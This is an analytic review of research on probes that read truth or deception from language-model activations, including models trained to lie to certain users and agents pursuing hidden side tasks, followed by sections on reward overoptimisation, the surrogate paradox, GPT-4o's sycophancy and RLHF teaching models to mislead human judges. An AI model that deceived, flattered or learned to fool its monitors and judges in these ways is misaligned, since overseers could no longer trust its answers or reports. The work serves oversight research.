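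On ally trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are identical, so fitting a probe to either one gives exactly the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show which label it tracks.

On rival trials, each label is the opposite of the other, which fixes how the two AUROCs are related. Suppose a probe gives scores of 2 and 5 to two rival trials with a secret bit of 1, and scores of 4 and 6 to two with a secret bit of 0. The trial with the 1 scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative cases swap places. Every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong order and vice versa, so the AUROC is 0.75. The same argument always gives

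AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

This identity follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any probe, including one with random weights. "The truth probe scored 0.006" and "the prescribed-answer probe scored 0.994" therefore describe the same result.

Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, using the true bit as the label in both cases. These are AUROCs for the true bit on held-out rival trials, measured at each model's final layer:

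| Model | Taught by | Answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (average of three runs) | Rewards | Always false | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | Always false | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% false | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% false | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Rewards | The same answer every time | 0.815 | 1.000 |
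| Mistral-7B | Rewards | The same answer every time | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the ally-fitted probe ranks rival trials in almost entirely the wrong order. The activations still encode the true bit, since the mixed-fitted probe uses the same activations and ranks these trials perfectly.

The mixed-fitted probe can't be the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would be right about rivals but wrong about allies, and the mixed-fitted probe had to fit both. It also can't be using a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and whether the user is a rival, because no such sum can match the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, as the truth does.

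The probes in the last two rows did not invert. These models had learned to tell the truth to allies but to give every rival the same answer whatever the secret bit, which is false about half the time. The prescribed answer on rival trials is still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracked it would have inverted here too. This suggests that the ally-fitted probes respond partly to the answer the model is about to give, whose correlation with the truth reverses in the first four rows but disappears in the last two. Jayabahu does not report the direct test, which would compare the probe's scores with both the prescribed and the actual answers on trials where the model makes a mistake.

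The results at different depths fit this explanation. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe still worked at layer 16 of 42, but in one run it fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and to zero by layer 29. The model has to produce its answer at the end of the network, so the answer probably influences the activations more there. The algebra is then the same as for negation, with the user's role in place of polarity. Jayabahu also draws this parallel.

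How often a model deceives does not predict whether its probe inverts. One Mistral model instructed to deceive answered every rival falsely, but the probe fitted on its answers to allies scored 0.970. That model also gave allies the wrong answer 47% of the time, so it was not playing the game reliably. In every recorded case where a model was truthful to at least 98% of allies and false to at least 99% of rivals, the final-layer probe scored 0.056 or less.

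### What the recovered bit is worth

The most important limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe that recovers it may be detecting a copy of the input carried through the network rather than something the model inferred.

Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model must infer the bit. A prompt might give the number of items in two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first queue holds fewer. The rule is sometimes reversed, so neither the numbers nor the rule reveals the bit by itself. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probe was not simply detecting a word from the prompt.

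But the inversion was much weaker in this version. In one run, the ally-fitted probe's lowest score was 0.374, and the model gave false answers to only 54.5% of rivals and correct answers to 73.3% of allies. Three attempts to teach the game with rewards failed when the model had to infer the bit. The near-zero scores for models that always deceive rivals therefore come only from games where the prompt states the bit and the answer is a single character.

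The mixed-fitted probe also had more examples, about 700 compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted one, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. We can conclude that the truth was recoverable, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The mixed fit also requires examples of deception with known answers, and a developer may have none from a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

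A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations to push it towards the truth, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, the ally-fitted direction changed more answers than the mixed-fitted one, even though it was the worse truth detector. A larger push in Qwen2.5-14B made 56.9% of answers truthful on rival trials where the bit was 1, but every trial received the same push, so it may have just favoured the answer 1.

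### Refitting the probe can create the reversal

Developers often fit a new probe for each version of a model or prompt, then compare the scores. A drop in the score can then come from a change in the activations or a change in the probe. To separate these causes, Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to the same unmodified Llama-3.1-8B model. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one version and froze it. For each of the other 14 versions, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on that version's ally trials.

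The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one version of the instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were applied to the same activations from the same trials, so the difference comes entirely from the probes' weights. Without the frozen probe for comparison, the refitted probes' range would seem to show that some instructions make the model hide the truth.

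Frozen probes can also fail. Jayabahu fitted probe directions in the stated-bit game and applied them unchanged to a version where the model had to infer the bit. The score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting either alone.

### Three explanations for a below-chance probe

A truth probe can score below chance on a deceptive model for three main reasons. The model may have lost the information, the information may have moved to another direction in the activations, or the probe may have been measuring something else from the start.

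A score far below chance is evidence that the model's internal state hasn't lost all information about the truth. A probe that scores 0.006 on about 150 trials is using something closely tied to the truth. In a game with two answers, though, the probe could be reading the false answer, which reveals the true one to anyone who knows it is false. A better test is to fit a new probe on labelled examples from both contexts and check it on held-out examples. If the new probe works, the information is still there. If it fails, the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

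A developer can test whether the information moved by applying the same fixed probe to the same inputs before and after the change. If the probe ranked deceptive cases correctly before the change but ranks them in reverse afterwards, the activations must have changed. If it already ranked them in reverse beforehand, the change did not cause the problem. Jayabahu's work with a frozen probe suggests that the information does not move far between instructions, at least along the direction the probe measures.

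Testing the third explanation requires cases where the possible targets disagree. Scoring the probe against the prescribed answer on rival trials adds no information, because the two AUROCs must sum to one. Trials where the model makes a mistake would be informative, as would a game with three or more possible answers, where knowing that one answer is false does not reveal the true one.

More than one of the explanations can apply. In three Llama-3.1-8B training runs that Jayabahu followed, the final-layer probe scored 1.000 until the model was deceiving at least 90% of rivals, then fell below 0.1 as deception became nearly universal. The truth could still be read from the middle layers, where probes scored between 0.86 and 1.000. Training clearly changed the final layer. But a probe that had always combined the truth with the upcoming answer would also have scored perfectly until the model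 reliably gave rivals false answers. Only a probe fitted on cases where the truth and the answer differ could have tracked the truth throughout.

### Deception probes and the prompts behind them

Many deception probes have a different ambiguity, because they may detect either lying or an instruction to lie. Developers give a model the same true sentence twice, with a system prompt that calls for honesty in one case and deception in the other, and fit a probe to predict which prompt was present. They usually leave out the last few words of the sentence to keep the probe from using its content.

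Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) fitted 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the words the probe covered. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, and no other single factor explained more than 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

A probe fitted with the default prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It scored only 0.374 on one of them, a set of questions about facts the model knows, asked in situations that give it a reason to lie. The reported average and spread imply that this was the only dataset where the probe fell below 0.5. A probe fitted with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset. The model and its responses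 were the same in both cases, so the score of 0.374 depends as much on the fitting prompts as on the model's behavior.

The figure of 0.697 is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues reported the best of the 23 prompt pairs they tried on the dataset. When they chose a single probe using separate validation data, the average over all ten datasets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Probes fitted on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed, but the general-purpose probes missed much of it.

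Jayabahu gives a formula for how well the two labels, "told to deceive" and "answered falsely", agree in a game where each trial occurs once with each instruction. On rival trials, let *d*₀ be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and *d*₁ the share under the deceptive one. The labels agree in a share

γ = ½[(1 − *d*₀) + *d*₁]

of cases. If the model always obeys, γ is 1 and the labels are perfectly aliased. A Qwen2.5-14B model that never lied under the honest instruction and lied 55.3% of the time under a mild deceptive one had a γ of 0.78, which leaves some cases for telling the labels apart.

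In trials with a deceptive instruction, Jayabahu found that probes fitted to detect the instruction did not consistently identify false answers. Only two tests, each holding out a different wording, had enough cases of both obedience and disobedience. At the final layer, one probe scored 0.607 and the other 0.080. A developer who used the second probe to catch lies would mostly have flagged honest answers.

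The type of lie also matters. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes mainly on ordinary lies and tested them on cases where a model falsely denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, five types of probe at two depths all scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe fitted on the false-denial dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, scored at least 0.94.

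Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. That is possible, but their probes could have been measuring caution instead. A false denial here probably resembles a polite refusal, while the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge. A probe that scores cautious replies as honest would fall below chance on this dataset even if the model's representation of lying had not reversed. Whether the probes fell below chance also depended on the layer and the model. On multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts, a logistic regression probe scored 0.64 at the shallower layer and 0.31 at the deeper one. In Gemma-2-27B, the probes scored between 0.35 and 0.54 on the false denials.

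Jayabahu also cites a study in which deception probes fell below chance on average after reinforcement learning that had never used their scores.

### Most probes weaken without reversing

Many deception probes stay above chance in new settings, including those in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*.

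*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated two activation probes and two other lie detectors on 31 language models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models, although one declined less than the other. A language model that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

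In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in the same kind of setting with more varied training data and larger probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and much of it distinguishes between targets that simpler datasets don't distinguish. In many transcripts, a model gives an honest or dishonest answer and then replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it answered accurately. All four combinations occur, so the probe can't detect a false reply from the first answer alone or from the word "Yes" alone.

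These probes were tested on AI agents, some of which were told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The probes detected the steps that served the side task with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. Among text monitors that saw only the agents' actions, the best scores were 0.977 and 0.976. In the second set, the probe's input included a question specifically about a hidden side task, because more general questions caused false alarms.

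Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal, so its denial was false, while the other model's was true. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. No monitor could do this from the denials alone. The probe might still be responding to whether the goal is familiar from training rather than to whether the denial is false. Asking the first model to admit to the goal would help distinguish these explanations, since the goal would be just as familiar but the statement would be true.

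## When does optimising a positively correlated signal make the target worse?

Optimising a positively correlated signal makes the target worse when the changes that raise the score do more harm to the target than the gain that usually comes with a higher score. The correlation need not reverse. The signal can rank answers perfectly both before and after training, even though the answers have become worse on average.

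Training a model on a score, or picking the highest-scoring of many answers, changes which outputs people get and may also change how the score relates to quality. Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a drug by a test result instead of by whether patients live longer.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate is an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one they care about, usually because it comes sooner or costs less to measure. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true outcome. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the formal criteria statisticians had previously proposed.

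*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only a positive association between surrogate and outcome. This definition suits oversight signals better, because a score is computed from an answer, and changing the score doesn't change the answer. The treatment is then the training or selection, the surrogate is the score, and the outcome is the target. Even if the surrogate did affect the outcome, knowing the sign of that effect would not be enough to exclude the paradox, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016).

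### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles. These beats were positively associated with cardiac death, and drugs could suppress them. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that this was enough to get the drugs approved.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to find the patients who responded, and only those patients entered the randomised trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months:

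| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo, and most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In August 1991 they stopped that part of the trial, again because of excess deaths.

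### Three routes to the paradox

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate could mislead in this way. The questions are whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, whether confounding might explain the association between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

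A treatment can improve a surrogate but make the target worse if it causes harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) considers trials that use a patient's disease progression at six months as a surrogate for survival. Chemotherapy can slow the cancer but also damage the heart, kidneys and lungs, and the measure of progression doesn't include that damage. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a closely parallel case in which self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking motorway on-ramps. The drivers stuck there barely affected the average.

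*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of confounding in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better. A reward model may learn to score answers by length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

Confounding of this kind removes the expected benefit, but it doesn't cause harm by itself. In the heart trial, damage to the heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would neither save nor kill anybody. The difference between 63 deaths and 26 means that either suppressing the beats or some other effect of the drugs must have been harmful. Similarly, padding an answer lowers its quality only if it has some bad effect on readers, such as wasting their time or making the argument harder to follow.

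VanderWeele's third question is about effects that don't chain across individuals. Earlier, positive links failed to chain because a feature raised the average without raising the whole distribution. Here they fail because the two links hold for different cases. Suppose a reward model favours detailed answers, and training has these effects on three kinds of prompts:

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Does training add detail? | Effect of added detail on quality |
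|---|---|---|---|
| Complex questions | 60% | No | +1 |
| Simple questions | 30% | Yes | −1 |
| Other | 10% | No | 0 |

Adding detail to every answer would raise quality by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on average, and training makes answers more detailed on average. But training adds detail only to answers that are better without it, so average quality falls by 0.3. This could happen if the model knows too little about complex questions to say more about them. The numbers are invented, but real preferences about length also vary, as they did between the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets that Le and colleagues used.

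This route probably doesn't explain the heart trial, because the doctors had already selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The surrogate therefore improved in nearly everyone who took the drugs.

### Perfect correlation, wrong conclusion

A stronger correlation does not protect against the paradox. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows this with a graph of two straight lines, one for treated and one for untreated patients. Within each group the surrogate predicts the outcome exactly, but the two lines differ.

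Suppose a language model's answers have an average score of 5 before training, and the quality of each answer equals its score. After training, the average score is 7, but the quality of each answer equals its score minus 3, so average quality has fallen from 5 to 4.

| | Average score | Average quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| After training | 7 | 4 | 1 |

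Training raises the average score by 2 and lowers average quality by 1. A developer who tests the reward model on the trained model's answers will find that it ranks them perfectly, and picking the highest-scoring of several such answers still improves quality. Pooling the answers from before and after training doesn't reveal the problem either. If the two sets are equally large and scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each, the pooled correlation between score and quality is still positive, at 0.32. The developer can see the harm only by comparing average quality before and after training.

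The lines in Baker and Kramer's graph differ in slope instead of height. They explain how this could happen with adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancerous. A drug might prevent many harmless adenomas but few dangerous ones, leaving patients with fewer adenomas, each more likely to turn into cancer. If the drug also makes dangerous adenomas more common or more likely to progress, the number of cancers can rise while the number of adenomas falls. They saw a partial parallel in a trial of finasteride, where fewer men on the drug had prostate cancer but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade.

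Training against a monitor could have the same result. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an AI agent's actions, and one in ten flagged actions is seriously harmful. Training cuts the flag rate to 5%, mostly by removing trivial violations, and three in ten of the remaining flagged actions are seriously harmful. Seriously harmful actions have then risen from 1% to 1.5% of all actions, even though the flag rate has halved and flagged actions are still worse than unflagged ones.

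A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Similarly, a reward model that works well for choosing among a model's answers may not be safe to train on, because training can produce answers the original model would almost never write.

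### Conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out, following work by Parast and colleagues. For a model trained on a score, they are:

- Higher-scoring answers tend to be better, both before and after training.
- Training shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards or leaves it unchanged.
- At every score, answers from the trained model are at least as good as answers with the same score from the original model.

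To see why these conditions are sufficient, we can split the change from the original model to the trained one into two steps. The first step gives the original model's answers the trained model's distribution of scores but keeps the original relation between score and quality. The first two conditions ensure that this doesn't lower average quality. The second step switches to the trained model's relation between score and quality, and the third condition ensures that this doesn't lower average quality either. In the example with perfect correlation, the first two conditions hold but the third fails. The first step raises average quality from 5 to 7, and the second lowers it to 4.

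A more demanding condition, the Prentice criterion, requires that the outcome have the same distribution with and without the treatment at each value of the surrogate. The two lines in Baker and Kramer's graph would then coincide.

The condition on scores is easy to check because it needs no labels. The condition on matched scores is harder because it needs labelled answers from the trained model. Developers can't get these before training, and they use a score because labels are expensive. Labels on the original model's answers help little, because few of those answers score as high as the trained model's. For example, if the original model's scores are normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and half of the trained model's scores are above 7, only 2.3% of the original model's scores are in that range.

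Developers could try to predict the new relation from earlier training runs. Baker and Kramer think this rarely works in medicine, because estimates from past studies are noisy and the relation will probably differ for each new treatment. That problem seems at least as bad for language models, since each training run changes how the model writes. Answers to VanderWeele's questions are also subjective, as *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* acknowledges.

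Even when the average improves, some cases can get worse. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* examines when a treatment harms individual patients despite a good surrogate. If the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, the treatment can harm someone only through a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. For this result to apply to a reward model, both conditions would have to hold on every prompt, which is much harder to establish than a good average.

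### Overoptimisation curves

Machine-learning researchers call this decline overoptimisation, and often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it for reward models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the standard for true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

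One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. This moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

R = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. Between these two points, more optimisation makes answers worse, but they are still better than with no optimisation. Beyond the second point, the developer would have been better off picking an answer at random.

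Suppose the peak is at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. With a proxy like this, best-of-*n* sampling can easily go past the peak but will hardly ever do worse than random choice.

For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

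which peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to achieve the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method says little about the other. It can also go much further, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The same kind of curve appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

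Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normal, then each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Noise makes quality rise less than the scores do, but quality always keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but not at the lengths that optimisation produces. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if they generalise better to unfamiliar answers.

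In all of these experiments, the target is the score from another model (the gold model), so they don't measure any mismatch between that score and what people want.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence in nats, the gain in their theory cannot exceed

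σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

where σ is the spread of true quality and *p* the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a simple fact about selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of *m* independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln *m*) above the mean. A curve of this form, with the gain growing as the square root of the logarithm of M, explained 97% to 99% of the variance in their experiments.

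The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with ln(*p*M), which increases slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons supports about 2.3 more nats of divergence and raises the cap on the gain by only 11%. The formula limits the gain but doesn't give the point at which the target starts to fall. Optimising beyond what the data support might waste effort or lower the target, depending on how the proxy behaves where it has no data.

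### Knowing when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of numbers showing how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Optimisation moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

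A two-dimensional version shows the mechanism. Let *x* measure how correct a model's answers are and *y* how padded they are, both starting at 0. The score is 2*x* + *y*, while true quality is 2*x* − *y*. Correctness can't exceed 1 and padding can't exceed 3.

| Stage | Correctness | Padding | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
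| Padding reaches its limit | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

At first, the score rises fastest when correctness grows twice as quickly as padding, which also improves quality. Once the answers are as correct as the model can make them, only more padding can raise the score.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward when both are drawn as arrows. The rule stops optimisation when the score gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, the arrows (2, 1) and (2, −1) are 53° apart, so the threshold is 0.8 × √5, or 1.79. The score rises by 2.24 per unit of movement until correctness reaches its limit and by 1 per unit afterwards, so the rule stops optimisation at the best point.

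The rule is cautious because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If quality were *x* + 2*y*, which is only 37° from the score, stopping at the same point would give a quality of 2 when 7 was possible. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer also has to estimate θ, either from some measurements of the true reward or from a guess about how accurate the proxy is, and the guarantee fails if the estimate of θ is too low.

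Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which used small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The pattern is therefore common even when nothing is designed to produce it, but 19.3% is not an estimate of the rate for reward models trained on human preferences.

### Low error with high regret

Regret is the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a given data distribution, optimising a reward model with low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which optimising a reward model with that error still leads to high regret.

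Average error gives little weight to rare outputs. If an answer has probability *q* in the test data and the average error is ε, the error on that answer can be as large as ε/*q*. With an average error of 0.001, the reward model could overrate a one-in-a-million answer by 1,000 points. Testing would almost never reveal this, but optimisation selects for overrated answers. For any fixed *q*, a low enough ε guarantees a small error, but some other distribution always has rarer answers, on which the error can still be large.

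Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. So even with the penalties developers use in practice, a good test score doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be good.

### Penalties for moving away

Although no penalty can make test error a sufficient guarantee, some penalties work better than others. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking requires the optimised policy to do worse than the base policy, proved a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

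true gain ≥ (1/*r*)(proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of P/Q − 1 over outputs drawn from the new distribution P, where Q is the old one. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². The bound guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain is more than 80% of that maximum if *r* is 0.6, or about 44% if *r* is 0.9.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare outputs much more than KL divergence does. Suppose training gives a probability of one half to an answer that the base model would write once in a million attempts. That answer adds about 6.6 nats to the KL divergence and 500 to √χ². If the base model would write it once in a trillion attempts, its contribution to the KL divergence roughly doubles, while √χ² rises a thousandfold.

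Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring divergence between occupancy measures, which include the situations a policy gets into, instead of comparing only its choice of action in each situation. In their simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action but can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The distinction disappears for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt. These are the median true rewards over five runs, with higher numbers better:

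| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimising a positively correlated proxy without a penalty made all four systems much worse than they were at the start. With the occupancy penalty, all four improved on the base policy.

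For the language model, almost all of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. Chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, chosen by true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. But chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice would probably do less harm.

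Gao and colleagues had found a more limited benefit from KL penalties. In their experiments, a penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping training earlier. It kept the model from moving too far from the initial model but didn't increase the gold reward achieved at a given distance. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### The GPT-4o update

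The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

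The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, but its launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and began returning to the previous version on 28 April.

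The OpenAI episode looks like the surrogate paradox. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were probably positively correlated with the target, yet the company judged the resulting model to be worse than the old one. The harm probably bypassed the surrogate, since an agreeable answer can please the user and still be bad for them. But OpenAI published no measured correlation and no before-and-after score for the target. It also released several changes together, so the episode can't show how much of the harm came from optimising the ratings.

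### Human approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both the signal and the target. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers using two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program.

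| Training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, approval went up but correctness barely rose. This shows a gap between the two rather than a reversal, in which training would have lowered correctness.

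For individual answers, however, training with the task-specific reward probably made approval a misleading signal. If half of a model's answers are right, Youden's index equals 1 minus twice the judges' error rate. On that assumption, the index would have fallen from 0.14 before training to −0.17 after it, so judges would have approved a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. This result doesn't depend on exactly half the answers being right. At the reported approval rate for wrong answers, the index is negative unless fewer than about 22% of the trained model's answers were right, which is unlikely when each question has only two options. (Wen and colleagues measured that approval rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the 22% is approximate.) With the general reward, the index would have stayed slightly above zero in the same test.

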